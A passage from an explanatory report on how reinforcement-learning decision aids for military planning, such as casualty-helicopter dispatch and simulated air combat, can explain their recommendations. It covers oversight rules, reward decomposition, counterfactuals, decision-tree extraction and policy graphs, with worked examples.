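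The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader than Directive 3000.09 and cover decision aids, because they apply to AI both in and outside combat. The most important one here is traceability, under which relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works in operations, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. It doesn't specify how much understanding is appropriate for a battle manager with a minute to decide. The directive explicitly requires AI in weapons to follow the principles, but developers of planning aids have weaker obligations.

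In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included weapons and tools to improve tactical decisions. The GAO compared them with the six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying the memo is "not a department instruction".

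Officials on four of the ten projects told the GAO that their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps, so these answers don't prove that the finished systems will be unsafe. A lack of staff may be a more lasting problem. The Pentagon's responsible AI division was authorized to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, probably too few to check the explanations in 300 projects.

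Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible for now because the passage is about future targeting.

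NATO comes closest to requiring explanations. Its 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among six principles of responsible use, under which AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent. The alliance kept the principles when it revised the strategy in 2024. They cover AI in defence generally, including decision aids such as the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. But the principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to apply them, so an officer could not use them to demand the reasons for a particular recommendation.

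The laws of war bind commanders whatever software they use to plan an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if they learn that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Article 57 doesn't mention explanations, but a commander who approves a machine's target without knowing what the identification is based on may struggle to show that the staff did everything feasible to verify it.

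"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time available. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the law does not require a staff to do an hour's research while a missile approaches. During planning, however, if an aid produces in eight seconds what used to take a crew 16 minutes, the staff can use some of the time saved for verification, unless the enemy's actions force an immediate decision. A commander who uses all of that time to approve more attacks would find it hard to argue that checking them was not feasible.

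## Explaining one recommendation from its values

The policy recommends H2 because H2's total is 2.5 points higher than H1's. To judge this, the officer needs to know where the 2.5 points come from and what would eliminate them. Developers can break the difference down by feature of the situation, by aim, or by the events expected to follow each choice. They can also search for a change in the situation that would reverse the recommendation.

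### Comparing the options term by term

If the policy uses a weighted sum, the software can compare two options one term at a time. It needs the immediate rewards, the weights and the features that each action would leave behind. The policy has already used all of these to make its recommendation. For the two helicopters, the subtraction looks like this:

| | Send H1 | Send H2 | H2 minus H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
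| Immediate reward | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Left by the busy sector (0.9 × 7 each) | 0 | 6.3 | +6.3 |
| Left by the quiet sector (0.9 × 2 each) | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Constant (0.9 × 18) | 16.2 | 16.2 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 28.5 | +2.5 |

H2 loses 2 points now and gains 0.9 × (7 − 2) = 4.5 later. The constant makes up more than half of each total, but it is the same for both options, so it can't affect the choice.

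The subtraction also shows how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the advice. H2 remains the better choice as long as a helicopter by the busy sector is worth more than about 4.2 points, which is almost 40% below the estimated 7. An officer therefore has reason to object if they think the fighting there has ended, but not if they think the sector is only a little quieter than last week.

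This method takes almost no computation, and the terms add up exactly to the difference between the totals. But the explanation gets harder to read as the formula grows. In Jenkins's dispatching problem, choosing H1 instead of H2 could change up to 20 of the 50 features, which makes up to 60 terms if the formula also includes squares and cubes. The software could instead show the officer two subtotals, one for H1 and one for H2, which would still add up exactly to the difference. If the formula multiplies a feature of H1 by a feature of H2, though, somebody has to decide which subtotal includes that term. The method doesn't work for a neural network, which has no separate terms to subtract.

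The main objection is that training can give related features weights that offset each other, and the comparison shows the officer each one separately. Suppose an analyst adds the number of crew members near the busy sector as a feature, and every helicopter has a crew of four. Training might then assign a weight of 15 to each helicopter and −2 to each crew member. A helicopter and its crew are still worth 15 − 8 = 7 together, so the policy behaves exactly as before. But the comparison now shows +13.5 for the helicopter and −7.2 for its crew, and an officer could easily conclude that the aid treats crews near the fighting as a liability.

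### Splitting the reward by aim

Commanders are more likely to have views about aims than about weights. Reward decomposition learns a separate action value for each aim, so the software can show which aims favour an action and which count against it. Earlier researchers had split rewards to speed up learning, but Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed the method for explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). They point out that many rewards are already sums of meaningful parts. The reward for the video game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth, but ordinary training uses only the total.

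The designer first writes the reward as a sum of parts, one for each aim c. Training then produces an action value Q_c(s,a) for each part, and these add up to the full action value Q(s,a). To explain why the policy prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the software computes a difference for each aim:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

Suppose the designers of the helicopter policy had separated urgent casualties, routine casualties and risk to aircraft:

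| | Send H1 | Send H2 | H2 minus H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent casualties | 14 | 19.5 | +5.5 |
| Routine casualties | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| Aircraft risk | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Total | 26 | 28.5 | +2.5 |

The 2 points lost on routine casualties come from this patient's longer wait. The 4.5 points gained later are 5.5 for urgent casualties minus 1 for extra danger to H1, which will probably fly more missions near the fighting if it stays where it is. A commander can usefully disagree with this explanation, for example by saying that the brigade can't risk losing another helicopter this week.

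A commander can easily read three differences, but not ten or more. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore propose a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Its first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The software totals the disadvantages, which here come to 3, then adds up advantages, largest first, until their sum is greater. The advantage for urgent casualties is 5.5, so it is sufficient by itself.

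The second part of the explanation lists enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in the first part was needed. Suppose another recommendation has advantages of 4, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 5 and 0.5. The disadvantages total 5.5, so the software lists the advantages of 4 and 3, which together outweigh them. The 4 alone would not outweigh the disadvantage of 5, so the software lists the 5 too. The officer reads three numbers instead of five and can still see why the choice was close.

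The short version can omit something important. For H2, the first part contains a single advantage, so any one disadvantage is enough for the second part, and the software picks the largest. The officer would read "better for urgent casualties, worse for routine ones" and learn nothing about the risk to aircraft. With only three aims, it would be better to show them all.

### Learning the parts together

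The parts must describe what the whole policy will do, not what would be best for each aim separately. Suppose one urgent and one routine call are waiting and only H1 is free. Collecting the urgent casualty is worth 10 points and collecting the routine one 6. A program that learns each part separately calculates the urgent part as if H1 will go to the urgent call, and the routine part as if H1 will go to the routine call. The parts then add up to 16, although H1 can fly only one of the missions and the best possible total is 10.

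A method called HRA makes this mistake. After each step, it moves every part toward that part's own best future:

sample for aim c = reward for c + γ × (highest Q_c in the next state)

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action with the highest total across all aims, a⁺, and use it to update every part:

sample for aim c = reward for c + γ × Q_c(next state, a⁺)

In the example, a⁺ is the urgent call. The urgent part becomes 10, the routine part becomes 0, and the total is correct. The paper proves that this procedure finds both the best policy and the correct value of each part if the program stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. It gives no such proof for neural networks, but in a small grid world the networks' values came very close to the exact ones.

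HRA failed in the same grid world, and the separate values show why. When the agent stood directly below a treasure, it walked into a wall and stayed there until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. HRA calculated the gold value as if the agent could still collect gold elsewhere, and the treasure value as if it could still take the treasure. Adding the two values made waiting score higher than either action.

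A third method learns all the parts under the policy the program follows during training, which includes random actions for exploration. Designers usually switch off these random actions before using the policy, so an explanation based on the training values might exaggerate the risk to an aircraft by counting crashes that only a random action could cause.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained networks to land a simulated spacecraft. The designers of the simulator had added small rewards to guide learning, for instance for getting closer to the landing pad. To the researchers' surprise, the explanations showed that near the ground these extra rewards largely determined the choice of action, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. The spacecraft still landed safely most of the time. But if the designers of a dispatching policy had added a small bonus for returning to base, they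 would want to know whether the bonus now determined which casualties had to wait.

Separate values can also reveal errors that would be invisible in the total. Aircraft risk can only subtract points, so a positive value for it must be an error. Juozapaitis and colleagues found impossible values of this kind in HRA and traced them to the software that adjusts the network's weights.

The method has to learn a separate set of values for each aim, and the designer has to split the reward by aim before training. Jenkins's reward would split easily by urgency, because every call has one urgency level. A reward of 10 points for holding a bridge without losing a company would be harder to split, because the points are earned only if both conditions are met. Developers could run a policy already in service in a simulator to estimate each aim's share of the values, but those estimates might not add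 up to the totals that the policy uses.

### Reward decomposition in air combat

Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues tried reward decomposition on a simulated dogfight in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024). The same team had already demonstrated the idea with two use cases in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023), which BAE Systems sponsored. They had reason to examine the policy because an earlier agent had performed inconsistently against a copy of itself, even when both started from equivalent positions.

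The researchers simplified the fight to two dimensions and gave the aircraft nine actions, such as slowing down while turning right. They weighted three rewards, giving 40% to pointing at the enemy, 40% to getting behind it and 20% to keeping a useful distance. A separate network learned the value of each reward, and the aircraft took the action with the highest total value.

In one case, the enemy was in front and within range, and the aircraft slowed down and turned right. The values for pointing at the enemy and getting behind it made up most of the total, but the other actions had almost the same values. One of them was to speed up and turn right, which the researchers had expected to score clearly lower because it would have put the aircraft in front of the enemy. A pilot who saw only the bars for the chosen action would not have learned that the policy gave a dangerous action almost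 the same value.

Another case compared two mirror-image starting positions, with the target flying straight ahead. The aircraft turned toward the target and closed in from the first position, but from the second it turned and stayed back. Twenty seconds into the second flight, slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of the reward for being behind the target, although the distance reward favoured speeding up.

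Saldiran and colleagues regard this contradiction as a sign of a problem with the policy. There probably was one, but the contradiction is weak evidence of it, since aims often conflict and the total is meant to settle those conflicts. The policy also treated two equivalent positions differently, which is better evidence. The decomposition helped by showing which reward was responsible for the difference.

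The values also fluctuated from moment to moment, which made them hard to follow during a fight. The researchers therefore averaged each reward's share of the total over regions such as "offensive", "defensive" and "head-on". These averages are easier to read, but a large share does not show that a reward influenced the choice. Only the difference between actions can show that. Routine casualties, for example, make up 13 of H2's 28.5 points but are a reason against sending H2.

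In the reported work, no pilot judged these explanations. The researchers compared the policy's preferences with what they thought a human operator would want, such as getting behind the enemy when on the defensive. That is a reasonable way to find faults in a policy, but pilots might disagree about the tactics or misread the charts. Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their display for reinforcement-learning experts, but *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested similar bars with non-experts.

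The main objection to reward decomposition is that it doesn't explain the estimate for each aim. An officer who learns that H2 is worth 5.5 points more for urgent casualties still doesn't know how many casualties the policy expects, or why. Milani and colleagues suggest adding a method that finds the training experiences behind each estimate, so that developers can see what to correct. Decomposition can also only divide up what the designers put into the reward, so if they left out crew exhaustion, no bar for it will appear. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, notes that the costs of using a system in the real world may be difficult or impossible to write as a formula.

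### Forecasting the consequences

Officers usually plan in terms of events, so replacing points with a forecast may help. The simplest kind of forecast gives a probability of success. Milani and colleagues describe a method that uses a memory of past episodes to estimate, for example, that one action completes the task 85% of the time and another 38%. These figures are easy to understand, but they don't show what would happen along the way.

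*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed a method that lets the user suggest an alternative plan. The dispatching officer might ask, "Why not send H1 and move H2 to the busy sector?" This is a better question than "Why not H1?" because it includes what the officer would do next.

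The program first turns the question into a policy. It adds a bonus to the value of each action that the officer mentioned:

Q for the officer's plan = Q of the trained policy + bonus

The bonus has to be large enough for the suggested action to score highest, so for H1 it would need to exceed 2.5 points. It shrinks as the simulated situation becomes less like the present one, so the alternative follows the officer's idea for a while and then gradually returns to the trained policy. A designer chooses how quickly the bonus shrinks.

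The program then simulates both plans and translates the results into terms the officer would use. Classifiers, each trained to recognise one condition, might detect "busy sector uncovered" or "urgent casualty waiting". Finally, the program removes everything the two plans have in common, such as this patient reaching hospital under both. The officer might read, "Your plan collects this patient nine minutes sooner but leaves the busy sector without a helicopter for 40 minutes."

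This is much closer to how a staff compares courses of action than a list of points is. But the program also needs a model of how the world responds to each action, a classifier for every condition and enough time to simulate two plans whenever somebody asks a question. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the computation could be a problem in large state spaces. They tried the idea only in a small grid world, where 82 survey participants chose between sample explanations.

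Contrast does not always make an explanation easier to understand, either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) found that people generally did better with a complete description of a policy than with an equally long list of its differences from another policy. People given the list had to keep the other policy in mind to make sense of it. This is probably easier for an officer who has just proposed the alternative.

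The main objection to the TNO method is that the future it describes may be unlikely. When outcomes are uncertain, the program can follow the most likely result at each step. Suppose the chance of an urgent call from the busy sector is 20% in each ten-minute period. Following the most likely result each time gives an hour with no urgent calls, but the chance of at least one during that hour is 74%. The officer would read about an uneventful hour and wonder why H1 had to stay behind. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the program could track many possible paths instead, but their explanation templates describe only one.

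*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and adds that small errors in a learned model of the world accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time would get all 14 steps of a sequence right less than half the time.

One way to avoid relying on a single path is to learn how often each situation is expected to come up over all possible futures. Yau, Russell and Hadfield trained such forecasts alongside the action values in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020). They subtracted one forecast from the other to contrast the best action with the second best. In a simulated taxi problem, this showed which parts of the route would change. The contrasts were noticeably fuzzier when the program used a neural network than when it used a table. Each contrast also combined the whole future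 into one picture, so it could not show when anything would happen.

### When each outcome should arrive

Ruggeri and colleagues' method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, puts the timing back. It gives a separate forecast for each future step. If O₀ is the expected outcome of the first step, O₁ of the second and so on, the action value is:

Q(s,a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

The outcome can be the reward, one part of the reward, or an event. For an event, each O is the probability that the event happens at that step. The officer could then see a timeline for each helicopter showing the chance of an urgent pickup in the next ten minutes, the ten minutes after that, and so on.

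To find these numbers, the program learns to predict how much of the outcome will occur within one step, within two steps and so on up to a chosen limit, and subtracts each total from the next. If it predicts 0.2 urgent pickups in the next half hour and 0.6 in the next hour, the second half hour accounts for 0.4. It learns from individual steps of experience and needs no model of the world. That experience can include actions the policy would not have chosen, so the program can also forecast what would follow from sending H1.

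Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each attempt to move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup around step 4 or 5 and a delivery around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed that the taxi would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from about step 18 onward. A reader can see from the two timelines that the policy has learned a fuel threshold, and roughly how long a delay falling below it causes.

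In another situation, the policy drove south to reach the passenger quickly. The forecast gave a probability of about 0.5 that the taxi would run out of fuel at step 6. Driving east had a lower value because the trip was longer and included a stop for fuel, with a comparable risk of running out. Both options were poor, which a single recommendation would not have shown. A commander who learned that the best option had about an even chance of failure might ask for more resources or postpone the mission.

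The forecasts were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event. The worst errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not choose, so a comparison with a rejected option could occasionally be badly wrong. Most errors were underestimates, which would be dangerous if the event were running out of fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable but suggest adding confidence intervals, which an officer would need.

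The method takes a lot of computation to train. The forecasts took five million training steps, ten times as many as the taxi policy, and each of six events needed its own set of forecasts. The taxi's situation consists of its position, its fuel and whether the passenger is on board, which is far simpler than the situation in a dispatching problem with 50 numbers. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well on such a problem, and the study did not ask any users to judge the timelines.

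The main objection is that separate probabilities don't show which events happen together. Suppose the timeline gives a 50% chance of an urgent call at three o'clock and a 50% chance that H1 will be busy then. If both happen in the same futures, half of all futures leave an urgent casualty without a nearby helicopter. If they never happen together, no future does. The timeline looks the same in both cases. Developers could add "urgent call while H1 is busy" as a separate event, but they would have to think of it before training the forecasts.

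### What would change the advice

An officer can also ask what would have to be different for the aid to recommend H1. The answer is a counterfactual, a situation that differs from the present one in some specific way. Milani and colleagues describe research on finding the smallest change to a situation that would make a policy choose another action, and they consider this a promising area for further work.

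The software needs the current situation, a list of the inputs it may change and a way to measure the size of a change. It looks for the smallest change that gives another action the highest total. With the helicopter formula, this takes only a little algebra. Sending H2 gains 4.5 points later, so the advice switches to H1 when the delay to this patient loses more than 4.5 points now. If nine extra minutes lose 2 points, and each further minute loses points at the same rate, the officer could read: "Send H1 instead if H2 would arrive more than about 20 minutes later than H1."

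That sentence is short, and the officer can check it by calling H2's crew. It also remains useful if H2 later runs into bad weather. Another counterfactual changes the urgency of the call. Under Jenkins's weights, a priority casualty counts ten times as much as a routine one. If this patient were a priority case, the immediate rewards would be 80 and 60, and the loss of 20 would far outweigh the later gain of 4.5.

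Counterfactuals can also expose a bad formula. If a tester added three more helicopters to the busy sector, the aid would still recommend H2, which would show that the policy doesn't account for when a sector has enough cover.

Such algebra doesn't work for a neural network, so the software has to search. Trying ten values for each of 50 inputs takes 500 calculations, but trying them for every pair of inputs takes 122,500. A computer can still do this, but the search might produce impossible combinations, such as a helicopter that is on the ground and in the air at the same time. Another method that Milani and colleagues describe learns to generate situations, including ones in which the policy's predicted performance is poor. Testers could use these to look for weaknesses, if somebody checks that the situations could really occur.

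Some researchers use "counterfactual" to mean a different action rather than a different situation, which can cause confusion. In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025), the factual scenario is the action that a simulated jet took, and the counterfactual scenarios are the other actions available at that moment. A heat map compares the rewards of the jet's actions. The researchers trained the jet with double deep Q-learning, a version of the deep Q-network that reduces its tendency to overestimate action values. The jet succeeded in 82.5% of 1,000 episodes.

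A heat map like this can show a pilot whether the chosen action was clearly better than the rest, but its usefulness depends on what the colours represent. A map of action values would show 26 for H1 and 28.5 for H2. A map of immediate rewards would show 8 and 6, which would make the recommendation look like a mistake. The success rate is evidence about the jet's performance, not about its explanations, and the study reports no evaluation by pilots, officers or anyone else. A buyer who asks for counterfactual explanations should specify whether they should vary the action or the situation.

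Deciding which change is smallest also takes judgement. Either eleven more minutes of delay or a higher urgency category would reverse the advice about H2, and no formula can establish which is closer to the present situation. Designers have to choose a measure of closeness, and their choice determines what the officer reads.

A more serious objection is that the software can change only the facts it has. For example, a search of the helicopter formula could not bring up H1's maintenance, because the formula leaves it out. The officer may confirm that H2 is less than 20 minutes slower and follow a recommendation that is wrong because of a fact the software lacks.

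## Explaining or simplifying the whole policy

A commander who will rely on a dispatching aid for a week needs to know how it usually behaves before the first call comes in. Officers who see only explanations of single recommendations will learn this one call at a time. If the aid usually keeps a helicopter by the busy sector, casualties in the quiet sector will wait longer, and the staff can move ground ambulances there in advance. If the aid turns down routine calls whenever the queue gets long, the commander may want to forbid that, or at least warn the units that will have to drive their own casualties to hospital.

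Topin and Veloso (2019) point out in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a trained policy gives an action for any situation but no plan, so the user can't look up what it will do later or what will result. To explain the whole policy, developers can either describe it in a simpler form after training or train one that people can read from the start.

### A decision tree that imitates the policy

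Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a popular method for turning a trained policy into a decision tree. It needs the original policy, that policy's action values and a simulator. The program works in rounds:

1. It runs the original policy in the simulator and records each situation together with the action the policy chose.
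2. It gives each situation a weight, which is the value of the best action there minus the value of the worst.
3. It draws examples at random from the record, favouring those with large weights, and fits a tree to them.
4. It lets the tree make the decisions in the simulator, looks up what the original policy would have done in each situation that comes up, adds these examples to the record and goes back to step 2.

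After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the best tree.

The tree has to make decisions during training because its mistakes lead to situations the original policy rarely reaches. For example, if the tree sends the last helicopter out of the busy sector, an urgent call may soon come in with no helicopter nearby. The original policy's record would contain few examples of what to do then.

The weights account for some mistakes being much worse than others. Suppose 100 calls come in, 90 routine and 10 urgent, and each requires a choice between H1 and H2. For a routine call, the policy scores H2 2.5 points higher than H1. For an urgent call, Jenkins's weights raise the immediate rewards to 800 and 600, and the policy scores H1 195.5 points higher than H2.

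| Tree | Choices that match the policy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always send H2 | 90 of 100 | 1,955 |
| Always send H1 | 10 of 100 | 225 |
| Send H1 if urgent, otherwise H2 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

A program that only counted matching choices would rate the first tree far above the second, even though the first tree loses almost nine times as many points. VIPER's weights make the program draw each urgent call about 78 times as often as each routine one, so the tree is very likely to learn the difference.

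The weights have a weakness when there are more than two options. Suppose two helicopters could serve an urgent call equally well. It doesn't matter which one the tree picks, but the situation still gets a weight of almost 800 points because refusing the call would be much worse. The program then focuses largely on a choice that hardly any tree would get wrong.

Developers can measure agreement between the tree and the original policy by counting matching choices or by adding up the lost value, as in the table. Bastani and colleagues prove that the lost value, averaged over the situations the tree itself reaches and multiplied by the number of steps, equals the reward lost by using the tree instead of the original policy.

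In the video game Pong, a simpler game modelled on it and a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, their decision trees performed as well as the neural networks they imitated, with fewer than 1,000 nodes. But a tree can earn the same reward through different choices, so equal performance doesn't make it an accurate description of the network. If officers will read the tree as an explanation, the developers should also report how often its choices match the network's in each kind of situation. The choices could match for 97% of all calls but only 60% of calls about mass-casualty attacks, which officers would have the most questions about.

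A tree that performs as well as the network could also replace it, which would remove any mismatch between the two. Bastani and colleagues intended this, because they wanted policies that a computer could check for safety. For the simpler version of Pong, they tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen would always return there within 40 steps. The check found a starting position from which the tree would lose. After they made the paddle slightly longer, the proof succeeded.

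A tester needs only the dispatching tree to check whether any branch sends the last helicopter from the busy sector to a routine call. Proving that no urgent casualty will wait more than an hour would also require exact rules for how the situation changes. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree never loses at the original Pong because they lacked such rules for the game. Nobody has exact rules for how an enemy will behave either.

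A tree can also be too large to understand as a whole. One with 999 nodes that splits in two at each branch has 500 end points, each with its own rule. An officer can follow the path to one recommendation, which might involve nine or ten conditions, but could not keep 500 rules in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the rules behind a choice by VIPER can always be traced, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. VIPER's trees are about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they don't offer the best tradeoff between size and performance.

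Some of a decision tree's size comes from the choice of input features. An officer can easily state the rule "send H1 if H2 would arrive more than 20 minutes later", but an ordinary tree tests one number at a time. If its inputs are the two arrival times, it needs a long series of branches to approximate the rule, such as H1 under 10 minutes and H2 over 30, then H1 under 15 and H2 over 35. If an analyst adds the difference between the arrival times as an input, one branch is enough.

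### A graph of what usually comes next

A tree gives the action for each situation, but not what the policy will do after that. Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs address this. Each node stands for a group of situations that the policy treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another after the policy acts.

The program starts from recorded steps, each with a situation, an action and the situation that followed. It discards any step where the current policy would have acted differently and sorts the rest by action. It then looks for features that still make a difference within each group. For a feature with two possible values, such as whether another helicopter covers the busy sector, the importance is:

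(average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(share without × share with)

Suppose the situations in which the policy sends H2 are worth 28 points on average when the busy sector has cover and 20 when it doesn't, and the sector has cover in 80% of them. The importance of cover is then 8 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 3.2 in size. The program splits a group in two if this number exceeds a threshold, so it would split this group if the threshold were 2.5. In their experiments, Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. The program keeps splitting until no feature's importance exceeds the threshold in any group, then counts how often each group leads to each of the others.

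Such a graph could show a commander that after the aid sends H2 to a routine call, the next decision usually concerns another routine call, and one time in five concerns an urgent call for H1. The splits also show which facts matter in each group. If the program never split a group by weather, the policy probably treats those situations alike in rain and sunshine, which the commander may object to.

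The simplification loses some differences between situations. The program groups situations partly by estimated value, on the assumption that similar values mean similar futures. But a quiet afternoon and a lull in a battle might have the same value, for example because more helicopters are on duty during the battle. If the next call is urgent 5% of the time on quiet afternoons and 45% of the time during lulls, and the group contains equal numbers of each, the graph will show 25%, which is wrong for both.

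These errors can build up because the graph assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Topin and Veloso therefore measured agreement by predicting the policy's actions several steps ahead and comparing the predictions with what it did. They used an invented manufacturing task in which making one item may use up others. The predictions were consistently correct when the results of actions were certain, but accuracy fell steadily with each further step when the results were partly random.

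They also tested whether the graph identifies the features that matter in a given situation. In a version of the task with about 33,000 situations, the graph classified features correctly more than 93% of the time after the program had been given only a tenth of the situations, and 98.7% of the time after it had been given 80%. The graphs stayed small even when the task had more than a billion possible situations.

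The results are good, but the task was easier than dispatching. The program used exactly computed values, while a learned value function contains errors that could lead to bad splits. The task also ends when the final item is complete, and Topin and Veloso suggest that a graph's size depends mainly on how many actions it takes to finish. Dispatching has no such end, so its graph might be much larger. Topin and Veloso were still running a user study when they published.

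### A few revealing situations

Commanders can also learn about an aid from examples. A program can simulate a month of calls, pick out ten and show what the policy did in each. It has to pick carefully, because the commander would learn very little from most calls. It could pick those where the best action is worth much more than the worst, the same difference that VIPER uses as a weight. It could also limit how similar the examples are, to avoid showing ten versions of the same emergency.

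Each example is accurate because it shows a real choice by the original policy, not an imitation. But the commander may draw the wrong conclusion from only ten examples. If all ten show fast responses to urgent calls, the commander may conclude that the aid generally responds quickly, even though routine casualties wait for hours. Developers could add some randomly chosen ordinary calls and some that the policy handled badly.

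The program also selects situations using the policy's value estimates. If the policy wrongly gives all actions nearly equal values when a crew is exhausted, the program will never pick such a situation, even though a tester would want to see it. Officers should therefore be able to choose some of the situations themselves.

Developers can better judge a summary like this by testing whether people who have seen it can predict what the policy will do in new situations. Counting how many of the summary's choices match the policy's doesn't measure its quality, because they always match.

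### Several aircraft at once

A description of one unit's behavior may not be enough when a policy controls a team. Suppose four aircraft each have a decision tree that matches the original policy 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four match at once only about 81% of the time. A single mismatch can spoil a tactic in which one aircraft distracts the enemy while another attacks. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts tree extraction to teams of agents.

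Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, reviewed explanation methods for multi-agent teams and adapted several of them to simulated air combat scenarios. They wanted to connect the learned tactics with reasoning that people can follow, and they expect the results to help with strategic planning and training military personnel. Both uses suit explanations of a whole policy, because planners and trainees have time to study a tactic, unlike a pilot in a fight. However, planners may gain insight into a model's behaviour without being able to predict it, so anyone relying on the explanations would first need evidence that planners can make those predictions.

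Armed forces are interested in the subject. The Swiss university SUPSI reports that a study by Selmonaj and Antonucci on making these systems easier to interpret won the best paper award at a NATO symposium on modelling and simulation. The study came out of a long collaboration with the Swiss defence ministry.

How a team makes decisions also affects what a summary can leave out. A doctoral thesis, *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), develops separate methods for centralised teams, where one policy chooses for everyone, and decentralised ones, where each member chooses for itself. A summary of a centralised team can describe the joint plan, but a summary of a decentralised team may also need to cover what each member knew. For example, two aircraft might attack the same target because neither could see the other.

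### Readable rules with learned numbers

Developers can write a policy's rules first and let learning adjust only the numbers in them, instead of simplifying a finished policy. In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (2025), Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose this for planning drone swarm missions. When they searched a large research database for publications since 2018, only eight of the 127 results specifically examined explainable decision-making for swarms.

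The proposal uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Experts write rules such as "if the risk is high and the task priority is low, postpone the task". The program converts each measurement into degrees of truth, so a battery at 70% might count as "sufficient" to a degree of 0.6 and "limited" to a degree of 0.4. The program then applies all the relevant rules and combines their results into one recommendation. This avoids a problem with decision trees, which can treat batteries at 49% and 51% as completely different.

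Reinforcement learning may change where "limited" begins and how much weight each rule has, but not the rules themselves. The explanation the operator reads comes from the same rules that produced the recommendation, so it can't be a justification that another program invented afterwards.

But the numbers can change what the rules mean. Suppose one rule is "if the battery is sufficient, continue" and another is "if the battery is limited, return". With equal weights, the drone at 70% continues, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4. If training doubles the weight of the second rule, its score rises to 0.8 and the drone returns, although the operator would read the same two rules as before. Training might also move the boundary so far that a battery at 90% counts as mostly "limited", which no operator would expect.

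Özcan and colleagues recognise this tension and suggest strictly limiting how far the numbers can move, making changes gradually so that people can oversee them, and also rewarding consistent rules and sensible language. An aid should also display the weights and the degrees of truth, since these can decide the recommendation. The framework is still a proposal. The researchers hypothesise that it will improve trust and decisions, and they plan to test it in simulated search and rescue missions with operators of varying experience.

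### Orders in plain words and priorities in the reward

A team from Airbus and the German armed forces made the policy's output readable but kept the policy as a neural network. Its simulator, ReLeGSim, represents battles in which one battalion tries to take an area and another defends it. In an early version, the network chose among 58,000 actions at each step. In *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022) replaced these with sentences of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. For example, the network can order two companies to attack an enemy unit from the left, and a human operator can check or change the order.

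Such orders are much easier to review than coordinates. They also mean that the network only has to choose the plan, because hand-written software handles the details of carrying it out. An officer can compare an order such as "attack left" with doctrine, the armed forces' guidance on how to fight, but can't learn from the order why the network chose the left.

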